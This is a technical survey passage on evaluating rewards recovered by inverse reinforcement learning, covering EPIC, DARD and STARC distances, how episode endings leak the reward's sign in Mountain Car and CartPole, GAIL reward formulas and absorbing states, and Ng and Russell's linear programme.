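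Returns can also be compared by rank. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward and its discount factor reproduce a person's preferences between trajectories. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking as under the reward, and Q is the number that have the opposite order. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. In a simulated task, a ranking by true returns can replace the person's ranking.

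For example, suppose two Mountain Car episodes reach the flag after 120 and 150 steps, and two others fail and score −200 each. A recovered reward ranks the successes correctly, puts both failures below them, and prefers the failure in which the car climbed higher. Five of the six pairs agree and one is tied only in the true returns, so the coefficient is 5/√(5 × 6), or about 0.91. It is below 1 only because the recovered reward distinguishes between the two failures, which may be sensible. If all four episodes had failed, every pair would be tied in the true returns and the coefficient would be undefined (0/0).

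### Retraining and regret

The retraining test measures what a reward leads an agent to do, without comparing the rewards themselves. The result is usually summarized as *regret*, the expected true return of an optimal policy minus that of the retrained one. If a near-optimal Mountain Car policy averages −110 and the retrained policy averages −128, the regret is about 18 steps, or 20% of the gap between the near-optimal policy and one that always fails, which scores −200.

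A solver that fails to learn from a good reward produces a false negative. Gleave and colleagues also describe false positives. Suppose an agent can reach states A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. If a learned reward ranks A first but C above B, the agent still goes to A, so the reward passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

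A theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows how weak the test can be when the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. In that case, if the expert is slightly random, using the logarithm of its action probabilities, log π(a|s), as the reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does, apart from scale. Behaviour cloning is enough to estimate this reward.

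The score also depends on which policy researchers evaluate. Many IRL methods train a policy alongside the reward, and that policy can do well even when the finished reward is useless, so testing the reward requires training a new policy on it from scratch. Gleave and colleagues tried two versions of adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by contrasting the expert's behaviour with the learner's, in a maze where a policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. The policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

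### A Mountain Car reward shaped by height

Harmless shaping can change the reward in Mountain Car substantially. With γ = 0.99 and the potential Φ = 10 sin 3x, which rises and falls with the height of the hill, the shaped reward is −1 + 0.99Φ(s') − Φ(s). Φ is set to zero once the episode has terminated.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still at the bottom | −1 | −0.9 |
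| Moving right from x = 0 to x = 0.04 | −1 | 0.19 |
| Moving left from x = 0 to x = −0.04 | −1 | −2.19 |
| Reaching the flag from x = 0.46 | −1 | −10.82 |

The recovered reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged because Φ is zero after termination. It looks like a poor recovery by direct comparison because it rewards climbing, penalises the backward swing that the car needs, and gives its largest penalty for reaching the goal. That last penalty only cancels the bonuses the car has collected for gaining height.

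Jenner and Gleave also require the potential to be zero at terminal states, and leaving this out can reverse the goal. Suppose a programmer measures height from another level, so that Φ = 10 sin 3x − 200, and keeps its value of about −190 at the flag. An episode that reaches the flag after T steps has a true discounted return of −100 + 100 × 0.99^T. The shaping adds −190 × 0.99^T and a constant for the starting state. Apart from that constant, the total is −100 − 90 × 0.99^T, which increases with T, so the best policy is never to reach the flag. If Φ = 0 after termination, the choice of level makes no difference. If the step limit truncates the episode instead, Φ should keep its ordinary value.

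### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore exactly these differences. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls it the pioneering work on distances between rewards. EPIC first converts each reward R to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

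S and S' are independent random states and A is a random action, from distributions that the researcher chooses. To see why shaping disappears, take a reward that consists only of shaping, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and let m be the average of Φ over the random states. The four terms of the canonical form are

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s')
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

and they add up to zero. The canonical form of a sum is the sum of the canonical forms, so adding shaping to any reward leaves its canonical form unchanged. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards, which removes the scale as well.

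The correlation also needs a sample of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. They tested its effect with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward of the maze except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the sample came from random actions and 0.00005 when it came from the expert, because both seldom went near that spot. With a mixture of the two policies, the distance rose to 0.40. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend a broad sample of plausible transitions. A mixture makes sense in Mountain Car for the same reason, since random actions seldom get the car out of the valley and an expert spends little time there.

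EPIC is cheap to compute. A quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds on the point-on-a-line task, where training policies on the rewards took over four hours. It also comes with a guarantee. In a finite task, the regret of using the optimal policy for the other reward is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how much the sample underrepresents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. K is at least 1. Since no regret can exceed the range of the reward divided by 1 − γ, the guarantee is loose. If ‖R‖ and that range are about equal, it only helps when D is below 1/16, even in the best case.

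### DARD: stay close to possible transitions

EPIC samples next states at random, so it evaluates rewards on some transitions that cannot happen. In Mountain Car, for example, the car may move from the valley to the flag in a single step. A reward formula can give a value for this transition, but a neural network trained only on real transitions will return an arbitrary one.

Wulfe and colleagues replaced these jumps in their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). The canonical form becomes

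R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

where S' is now a state that can follow s, and S'' is one that can follow s'. In Mountain Car, these are the few states that the three throttle settings produce. This requires a simulator or a learned model of the dynamics. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but they are at least close together.

They compared the two distances on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, using two neural networks, one trained directly on reward values and the other on preferences. They computed the distances below from transitions generated by random actions.

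| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Network trained on reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Network trained on preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

DARD ranks the two networks correctly, while EPIC reverses them, though the DARD distances are closer together than the returns would suggest. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. They mention smooth rewards with short time steps as a typical case, and Pendulum fits that description fairly well.

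### STARC and the dispute over regret

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC doesn't control the regret that matters to a user, which is the return lost relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. They object to the ‖R‖ in EPIC's guarantee because it can be enormous when that gap is tiny.

For example, two Mountain Car rewards could assign the same large random values to impossible jumps between states, and small values of opposite sign to the steps the car can make. Skalse and colleagues define EPIC with s and s' sampled independently, so almost every sample is an impossible jump and the distance between the rewards is close to zero, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. The EPIC guarantee still holds, but only because the large values make the permitted regret far greater than any regret the car could incur.

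Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One member uses the canonical form

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s)],

where S' follows the real dynamics and V is the value function, under R, of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. This is how much better action a is than that policy's average choice in state s. The method then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that in finite tasks, the worst-case regret, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times this distance and at least another constant times it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adopts a STARC distance as its standard measure.

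The disagreement is partly about what the distance is for. Gleave and colleagues wanted EPIC to stay valid when the dynamics change, because a transition that is impossible under the current dynamics may matter under new ones. They also note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the dynamics. This makes STARC more relevant for a retraining test in the original task, and it can use the new dynamics for a transfer test if the researcher knows them.

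Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. STARC was less accurate on Reacher, which has continuous states. It estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it as 0.90, when the correct value was 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which always raises the estimate. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, so on a continuous task like Pendulum, STARC is better for ranking several rewards than for judging one.

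Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object to STARC because estimating a value function can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. They also found that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data contain rewards for only a few of the possible transitions. For example, a robot that moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid has fewer than 400 possible transitions, while EPIC's averages range over at least 10,000. Their own distance, SRRD, adds more averages to the canonical form to compensate. Missing transitions are less of a problem in the classic control tasks, where researchers can usually evaluate both rewards on any transition they choose.

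The evidence that a small distance predicts good performance is mixed. In the maze experiment, learned rewards with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 led to returns close to the expert's, and those with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 led to very poor ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports EPIC distances for rewards that language models wrote for simulated robots. These averaged 0.2 to 0.45, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for random rewards. But closeness to the reference reward didn't predict the trained robot's score, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 on two groups of tasks. One reason may be that the transitions came only from competent policies, a narrow sample of the kind Gleave and colleagues warn against. Another may be that the score measured success at the task rather than the reference reward. EPIC seems able to separate good rewards from very poor ones,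 but there is little reason to trust it for ranking rewards that are all fairly close to the reference.

### Why constant rewards leave nothing to compare

None of these distances works on standard Mountain Car or CartPole as the library records them. Let the reward be the same number k on every transition. Its EPIC canonical form is

k + γk − k − γk = 0.

The DARD form gives the same sum. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere has no variance, so its correlation with anything is undefined (0 divided by 0), though rounding errors may turn it into an ordinary-looking number. EPIC removes shaping, so the height-shaped reward also becomes zero if the sample leaves out the final step.

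In STARC, the value function of a constant reward k is k/(1 − γ), and the canonical form is again zero. Skalse and colleagues leave the zero reward as it is, so the distance is defined. With the usual norm, however, the distance is exactly 1 for every recovered reward, good or bad, whose canonical form isn't also zero.

The rule for ending an episode defines the goal, so the comparison has to include the final state, which the library leaves out. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes final states in its problem definition.

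With such an end state added, Mountain Car's reward is 0 in that state and −1 everywhere else. Let p be the share of end states among the random states. For any reward that depends only on the current state, the EPIC form simplifies to γ(R(s') − R̄), where R̄ is the average reward. In Mountain Car this is γ(1 − p) if the next state is the end state and −γp if it isn't. CartPole gives the same two values with opposite signs. EPIC can now compare a recovered reward with the target, but the target only marks the end state with a plus or minus sign. A learner that knows when episodes end may therefore have little left to discover except the sign.

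Acrobot's recorded reward changes only on the step that reaches the target height, so EPIC is undefined there too if the sample contains no such step. In continuous Mountain Car, EPIC can be misleading instead. If the sample contains no successful step, only the penalty on force varies, so a recovered reward consisting only of that penalty gets a perfect EPIC distance of 0, even though the best policy under it is to stand still.

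Pendulum's reward varies throughout the episode, so it has none of these problems and needs no extra state. Its EPIC canonical form is γ times the next state's reward for angle and speed, plus the reward for torque, minus a constant. If angles, speeds and torques are sampled independently and uniformly over their full ranges, a recovered reward that omits the speed term has an EPIC distance of about 0.28 from the true reward. Omitting the torque term gives a distance of only about 0.0002, and rewarding torque instead of penalising it gives about 0.0003. Either torque error would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

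## What the end of an episode gives away

In Mountain Car, Acrobot and CartPole, an IRL method can match the expert by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. The episode ends when the agent succeeds or fails, and the agent then stops collecting reward. A constant negative reward is therefore enough to send the car to the flag, and a constant positive reward is enough to keep the pole up.

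### Why the sign is enough

Suppose a method returns the same reward c for every step. An episode of T steps then has the return

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

or cT without discounting. The fraction (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) grows with every extra step. If c is negative, the best policy ends the episode as soon as possible, and if c is positive, the best policy makes it last as long as possible. The size of c makes no difference.

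With γ = 0.99 and c = −1, a Mountain Car episode that reaches the flag after 110 steps returns −66.9, and one that runs to the 200-step limit returns −86.6. With c = 1, the same two episodes return 66.9 and 86.6, so the car does better by staying in the valley.

With the right sign, the constant is the true reward of Mountain Car or CartPole, up to scale. In Acrobot, the reward of 0 for reaching the target height doesn't change the ranking of policies. A method that picked the sign at random would be right half the time. Once a method has the right sign, only the ordinary forward problem remains. That can still be hard, because the solver has to find the flag in Mountain Car, but it doesn't involve inferring a goal.

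The recovered reward doesn't even have to be constant. Suppose a method assigns each Mountain Car state an arbitrary value between −1.2 and −0.8. Without discounting, a car that reaches the flag in 110 steps loses at most 132 points, while one that spends all 200 steps in the valley loses at least 160. The best policy under this reward therefore still drives to the flag, in at most 165 steps.

If every episode lasts N steps whatever the agent does, a constant reward c gives every policy the same return, c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ). Such a reward can't guide the agent, so a method can match the expert only by learning which states or actions the expert prefers.

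Cutting all the recordings to the same length does little to hide the ending rule, because the simulator still ends the episode at the flag, both while the method trains its own policy and during a retraining test.

### What a constant reward achieves in each task

| Task | Best policy under −1 per step | Best policy under +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the flag as fast as possible (the expert's policy) | Stay away from the flag |
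| Acrobot | Swing up as fast as possible (the expert's policy) | Keep the free end low |
| CartPole | Drop the pole or run off the track at once | Balance (the expert's policy) |
| Continuous Mountain Car | Reach the flag as fast as possible | Stay away from the flag |
| Pendulum | Any policy | Any policy |

Pendulum's episodes already have a fixed length, so the sign is worthless there.

Continuous Mountain Car is a mixed case because its true reward also penalizes force. A policy trained on −1 per step ignores this penalty and drives at full throttle, but scores only a few points below an expert that uses less force. Only those few points depend on whether the method learned the penalty. A method that recovered the penalty exactly but missed the goal bonus would do far worse, because its agent would stand still and score zero.

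### Reward formulas with a built-in sign

Some methods are biased towards positive or negative rewards before they receive any data. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier called the discriminator. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than from the learner. Training alternates between updating the learner's policy using a reward computed from D and updating the discriminator on the learner's new behaviour. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) works similarly, but its discriminator has a special structure from which a reward can be extracted.

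The researcher chooses the formula that turns D into a reward. Three are common:

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Positive only |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Negative only |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either sign |

All three formulas rise with D, so each rewards the learner for resembling the expert. They differ in sign, which matters because the agent receives zero reward forever after an episode terminates. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trace the bias to this difference in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The positive formula makes ending the episode the agent's worst option, however unlike the expert it would otherwise behave, while the negative formula makes ending it the best option.

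Their example of the harm has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. A learner goes from start to middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. Moves from start to middle make up half of the total for both. Moves from middle to goal make up half of the expert's total and a quarter of the learner's, and the step back is the learner's remaining quarter. The best possible discriminator therefore gives D = 1/2 for start to middle, 2/3 for middle to goal and 0 for the step back.

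Under −log(1 − D), the rewards for those moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms, which changes only the scale.) With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. The detour would have a lower return than the expert's route only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last move.

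Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, analyses a similar case, where a perfect discriminator gives a reward of r for the expert's action and nothing for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect r, or it can step back for nothing, step forward for r, and repeat this forever, for a discounted return of γr/(1 − γ²). Looping gives a higher return whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618, and hardly anyone trains an agent with γ below that. In Mountain Car, the same incentive would make it better for the car to keep rocking through states the expert also visited than to reach the flag.

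Kostrikov and colleagues report that the formula that allows both signs gives mostly negative rewards early in training. An untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low, and the reward negative, for most of what the learner does. The learner then often ends episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert. In CartPole, it would end them by letting the pole fall.

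### A third of expert performance without an expert

Kostrikov and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, to measure how well an agent can do from the reward's built-in sign alone. They replaced GAIL's discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the positive formula gave the agent a reward of 0.69 on every step. Without demonstrations or a learned reward, the agent reached an episode reward of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behaviour cloning achieved with demonstrations.

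Hopper's true reward also depends on how fast the robot moves forward, which a constant reward cannot reflect. This probably explains why the agent stopped at a third. CartPole's true reward is the same at every step, so 0.69 per step only changes its scale, and the untrained discriminator would provide everything an agent needs to reach the expert's level.

Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. GAIL with the positive formula completely failed to recover the expert's policy from 600 human demonstrations.

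Wang compared eight formulas on six simulated robots, using GAIL with five expert demonstrations for each. These are the results for the three common formulas on five of the robots, on a scale where 1 is about the expert's level:

| Formula | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.101 | 1.007 | 1.069 | 1.101 | 0.913 |
| log D | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 1.104 | 0.887 |
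| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 1.105 | 0.912 |

Only the positive formula works on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, which end the episode when the robot gets into a bad position. The choice of formula hardly matters on HalfCheetah and Reacher, which have fixed-length episodes. All eight formulas scored between 1.085 and 1.107 on HalfCheetah and between 0.887 and 0.924 on Reacher. This is strong evidence that the formula's sign matters because of the ending rule, not because it affects the quality of the learned reward.

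Another of Wang's formulas, e^D, shows that the right sign isn't always enough. It is always positive, but its values lie between 1 and 2.72, so even behaviour quite unlike the expert's earns at least 1. It scored 0.562 on Hopper, 0.243 on Walker2d and −0.008 on Ant. Wang suspects that this high minimum harms early training. When the true reward depends on more than survival, a large constant can obscure the part of the signal that reflects those other factors.

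Wang concludes that the positive formula works well on typical control tasks, contrary to Kostrikov and colleagues. But none of the six tasks rewards the agent for ending an episode quickly, so the comparison couldn't reveal the failure that Kostrikov's group found with the robot arm, whereas a test on Mountain Car or Acrobot could have.

### Learning a reward for the end

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by letting the method learn what the end of an episode is worth. They added to every terminated episode the permanent final state that the simulator leaves out, which they call an *absorbing state*. An extra input marks this state: it is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and in the absorbing state all the ordinary inputs are 0. The discriminator sees absorbing states from both the expert and the learner, and assigns them a reward as it does any other state. The return from the last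 ordinary step onwards becomes

r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …,

where s_a is the absorbing state. The added terms sum to γr(s_a)/(1 − γ), but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much less stable when they put in this sum directly than when the algorithm estimated the value step by step.

The correction makes the untrained discriminator harmless. If it outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state too, the agent earns the same c before and after the end. An episode that ends after T steps is then worth

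c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^T c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ),

which doesn't depend on T. With the correction and a more data-efficient training algorithm, the method quickly learned the robot-arm tasks that GAIL had failed on.

This is an improvement for someone who wants a robot to imitate an expert, because the same formula now works whether the expert is trying to end the episode quickly or keep it going. But it doesn't make Mountain Car or CartPole a better test of IRL, because the discriminator now has an input that marks the end of an episode, and that input alone can reveal the sign of the reward. A Mountain Car expert's recordings contain the absorbing state, while an untrained learner almost never reaches it. In CartPole, an expert who balances until the step limit leaves recordings with no absorbing states, while an untrained learner reaches one within a few dozen steps. The discriminator can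 therefore separate expert from learner in both tasks without using position, velocity or angle.

The documentation of imitation, an open-source Python library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, also objects that the correction leaves the information in place and only gives every algorithm an equal chance to exploit it. Designers write ending rules by hand for each task, with the goal in mind, and real tasks seldom come with such a rule. Whether an algorithm can learn one bit from such a rule therefore predicts very little about how it would do on a real task.

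### Two small tests for a built-in sign

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the three-state example into two diagnostic tasks. From the first state, the agent always moves to the second. From the second, it can go back to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. The episode also ends after ten steps. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. An agent that starts in the first state can end the episode after two steps or continue for ten, so the best return is 10 in EarlyTerm+ and −2 in EarlyTerm−.

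Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps, using demonstrations from an optimal policy and mostly default settings. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. A random policy lasts 3.875 steps on average, so an agent that always continues in EarlyTerm− would score about −3.3. They cut off negative scores at −1 for that task to keep it comparable with the others.

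They tested three implementations of GAIL. The versions from the imitation library and from Stable Baselines, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. A version from code by the researcher Justin Fu did the opposite. The imitation library's version would therefore probably beat Fu's on CartPole and lose to it on Mountain Car. If a paper reports that a new method beats GAIL on one of these tasks, a reader needs to know which code and formula the baseline used.

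Freire and colleagues also tested deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP), which fits a reward to comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. Their implementation compared pieces of equal length. In EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, all pieces of equal length have the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information and the reward model stayed at its random initialisation. Some runs still reached the expert's level while others did no better than random, unintentionally reproducing the coin toss from the derivation above. A researcher who ran only one or two seeds could have reported a success.

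An algorithm that passes both tasks is probably not strongly biased toward positive or negative rewards. Passing doesn't show whether it can recover a goal, because the reward in these tasks is constant and the algorithm only has to learn its sign.

### Making every episode the same length

The imitation library's documentation strongly recommends testing only on tasks with fixed-length episodes. It cites the 2017 work on human preferences by Christiano and colleagues, who removed variable-length episodes so that human feedback would be the agent's only guidance.

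Changing only the episode length would make the tasks useless. If CartPole always ran for 500 steps and gave a reward of +1 on each, even after the pole fell, every policy would be optimal and the expert would have nothing to learn. The true reward therefore has to be 0 once the pole has fallen or the car has reached the flag. Every policy then has the same return as in the original task, so scores can be compared with published ones if the step limit is the same.

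The Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications (seals), a companion project of the imitation library, provides such tasks. According to *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020), its adapted benchmarks aim to remove side channels that carry information about the reward, such as episode boundaries or a game score shown on the screen, and to include in the observations everything needed to compute the reward. The suite has its own versions of CartPole and Mountain Car. Its package page, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, uses seals/CartPole-v0 as its example, and HumanCompatibleAI's *PPO Agent playing seals/MountainCar-v0* provides a trained policy for Mountain Car.

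The seals code includes a wrapper, software that sits between the agent and the task, for adding an absorbing state to "environments like MountainCar". The wrapper passes on every step unchanged until the original task signals the end of an episode, and then hides that signal. From the next step on, it ignores the agent's actions, repeats the last observation and gives a reward of 0. The wrapper never ends an episode, so a separate step limit must end it.

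If an expert reaches the flag after 110 of 200 steps, the last 90 steps of the recording repeat a single observation of a car just past x = 0.5, with whatever speed it had on arrival. A constant reward no longer works, because it gives every policy the same return. The recovered reward has to be higher near the flag than in the valley.

This test is better but still easy. A reward equal to the car's position would pass it, since the flag is as far right as the car can get and the wrapper lets the car stay there. Nearly half of the expert's data is also from the goal, which is more help than most real demonstrations give.

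The wrapper lets a researcher replace the repeated observation with a special one, such as a row of zeros. That seems a poor choice for tests of IRL, because the special observation would work like Kostrikov's extra input, and a method could again succeed by learning whether that one observation is good or bad.

CartPole also requires a choice between freezing the fallen pole and letting the physics continue. If the physics continues and the reward depends only on the current angle, the agent may be able to swing the pole back up and start collecting reward again. That is a reasonable task, but its returns differ from those of the original task.

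A second wrapper in seals hides the end of an episode by starting a new one immediately, so several attempts run together as one long episode. This can also reveal information. PavelCz (2022) pointed out in *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper*, a proposal to change the wrapper's code, that the jump from the end of one attempt to the start of the next appears in the data as a single transition. In Mountain Car, the step that reaches the flag would seem to drop the car at the bottom of the valley. The proposal added a mode that keeps the last observation and then inserts an extra step for the restart, with a reward of 0. A reviewer objected that 0 isn't neutral in every task. The developers made the value adjustable, with 0 as the default, and kept the old behaviour as the standard mode.

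Restarting is a bigger problem on the classic tasks than that discussion suggests. In the standard mode, CartPole gives a reward of +1 on every step of the long episode, so dropping the pole doesn't lower the score. With the extra step included, each fall loses one point, so an agent that drops the pole every ten steps would still score 455 out of 500. Mountain Car has a similar problem because its reward is −1 on every step, so reaching the goal gains little or nothing. Automatic restarts make sense for tasks whose reward varies within an attempt, but Mountain Car and CartPole need an absorbing state.

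### When a natural ending is acceptable

By default, the imitation library stops with an error if GAIL, AIRL or DRLHP is trained on a task whose episodes vary in length. Researchers can turn off this check with the `allow_variable_horizon` setting, but the developers don't support its use and won't tune their algorithms for such tasks. The check doesn't apply to behaviour cloning or to DAgger, a related method in which the expert supplies the right action for states the learner visits. Both fit individual state-action pairs and don't use episode length.

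Natural endings speed up training because they cut out the part of an episode in which the agent can no longer affect the outcome. If an untrained CartPole agent drops the pole after 20 steps, 480 of the 500 steps in a fixed-length episode show a pole that has already fallen. With fixed-length episodes, IRL methods repeat these wasted steps every time they rerun the solver. Absorbing states also take extra code, which Wang counts against Kostrikov's correction.

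Natural endings are also part of some real problems. A robot that falls down a staircase has finished its run, even if the software doesn't end the episode. If a learner will have this information when it is in use, it can reasonably have it during a test. The objection then applies only to what researchers conclude from the result.

The imitation library's documentation allows three exceptions. Researchers may study the bias itself, for example by comparing fixed-length and variable-length versions of a task. They may use variable-length tasks in software tests that only check whether an algorithm still runs. They may also keep an ending rule that is trivial compared with the behaviour they want, if they disclose it prominently. The documentation's example is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube, with the episode ending if it falls over. Knowing that falling is bad helps a little, but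 most of the problem remains. CartPole doesn't qualify for this third exception, because not falling is the whole task, and neither does Mountain Car.

The sign is less informative when a task has both good and bad endings. Wang notes that an agent with a negative reward on every step will end the episode as quickly as it can, even if that leaves the task undone. Suppose Mountain Car had a cliff at its left edge instead of a wall, and driving off it ended the episode. If the cliff were quicker to reach than the flag, a policy trained on −1 per step would drive off it. To match an expert who reaches the flag, a method would have to learn that the flag is a better ending than the cliff, which a constant reward can't represent.

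For any task with a natural ending, researchers can measure the size of the problem by training one policy on +1 per step and another on −1 per step, then reporting the better score next to the IRL method's. Kostrikov's untrained discriminator was in effect the +1 baseline for Hopper, and it reached one third of the expert's performance, so a learned reward could still account for the other two thirds. On the standard versions of Mountain Car and CartPole, no recovered reward can beat the better baseline, because its constant is the true reward.

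## Rewards built from chosen features

A recovered reward is easiest to inspect when it is a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features. For example, a negative weight on the square of a pendulum's speed shows that the reward penalises fast swinging. The reward can still be nonlinear, because a feature may be any function of the state. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) combines its reward terms in this way and credits Ng and Russell with the reasoning that a linear sum keeps the computation feasible while the features can supply the nonlinearity.

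### Ng and Russell's linear programme

If the reward is R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), with unknown weights α, values add up in the same way:

V(s) = α₁V₁(s) + … + α_dV_d(s),

where V_i is the value that the expert's policy would have if φ_i alone were the reward. A researcher with a model of the task can compute every V_i in advance, before knowing any of the weights.

Because the reward in a state is the same for every action, only the values of the next states matter when two actions are compared, as Oh derives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a state s and an alternative action a, define the margin

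D(s, a) = E[V(s') after the expert's action] − E[V(s') after a].

The margin is linear in the weights, and it should never be negative. Ng and Russell sample a finite set of states S₀ and choose the weights that

maximise Σ_{s in S₀} min_a p(D(s, a)), subject to |α_i| ≤ 1 for every i,

where p(x) = x if x is at least 0, and p(x) = 2x if x is negative.

The minimum compares the expert's action with the best alternative. Many rewards fit the constraints, and maximising the sum chooses among them. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every constraint, but its margins are all zero, so any reward that separates the expert's action from the others has a larger sum. The function p allows constraints to be violated but gives each violation double weight.

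The bounds stop the programme from improving the objective just by scaling up the reward. Suppose the reward in Mountain Car is a constant c per step, without discounting, and that in some state the wrong throttle setting makes the trip to the flag three steps longer. The margin there is −3c, so this state adds 3 to the objective if c = −1 and subtracts 6 if c = 1. Without a bound, c = −100 would be better still, and the programme would have no solution because the scale of a reward is arbitrary.

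A standard solver can handle the minimum and the double penalty because p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x. The solver needs one extra variable for each sampled state, and that variable cannot exceed D or 2D for any alternative action. With 5,000 sampled states and two alternatives to the expert's throttle setting, that makes 20,000 inequalities, a modest number for such software.

### Two goals on the same hill

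Ng and Russell tested the programme on Mountain Car with a true reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the goal. The recovered reward could depend only on the car's position and was a weighted sum of 26 Gaussian functions, bell-shaped curves spaced evenly about 0.07 apart along the track. *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, slides by programmers who tried to repeat the experiment, adds that the original model divided position and velocity into a 120-by-120 grid and that the programme used 5,000 states.

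Like the true reward, the recovered one was a roughly constant penalty along the track. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, reports the same outcome from a reimplementation with 26 Gaussians. The example with the constant c shows why this was likely to work. If all 26 weights are −1, the overlapping Gaussians add up to an almost constant penalty. The model already contained the rule that the trip ends at the flag, so the programme had to find little more than the sign of the reward.

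The second version of the experiment is much more informative. Ng and Russell kept the hill and the 26 Gaussians but changed the true reward to 1 when the car was between −0.72 and −0.32, around the bottom of the valley, and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.99. The best policy is to get to the bottom quickly and stay there, which a constant reward can't produce, whatever its sign. The programme again recovered the main structure, with higher rewards around the valley floor, but it also produced an artefact towards the right-hand end. Ng and Russell attributed the artefact to starting states from which the car can't avoid shooting off the right end of the hill. Every action in those states has the same result, so the expert's choice gives no information about the reward.

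Using the same features for two goals guards against choosing features to suit a known answer, because the same bumps can hardly favour both the flag and the valley floor. However, both experiments started from the expert's complete policy and a model of the physics, which provide far more information than a set of recordings. Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from recorded trajectories and estimates values by simulation. Lecture slides from Brown University describe that proposal as an important first step but not very practical.

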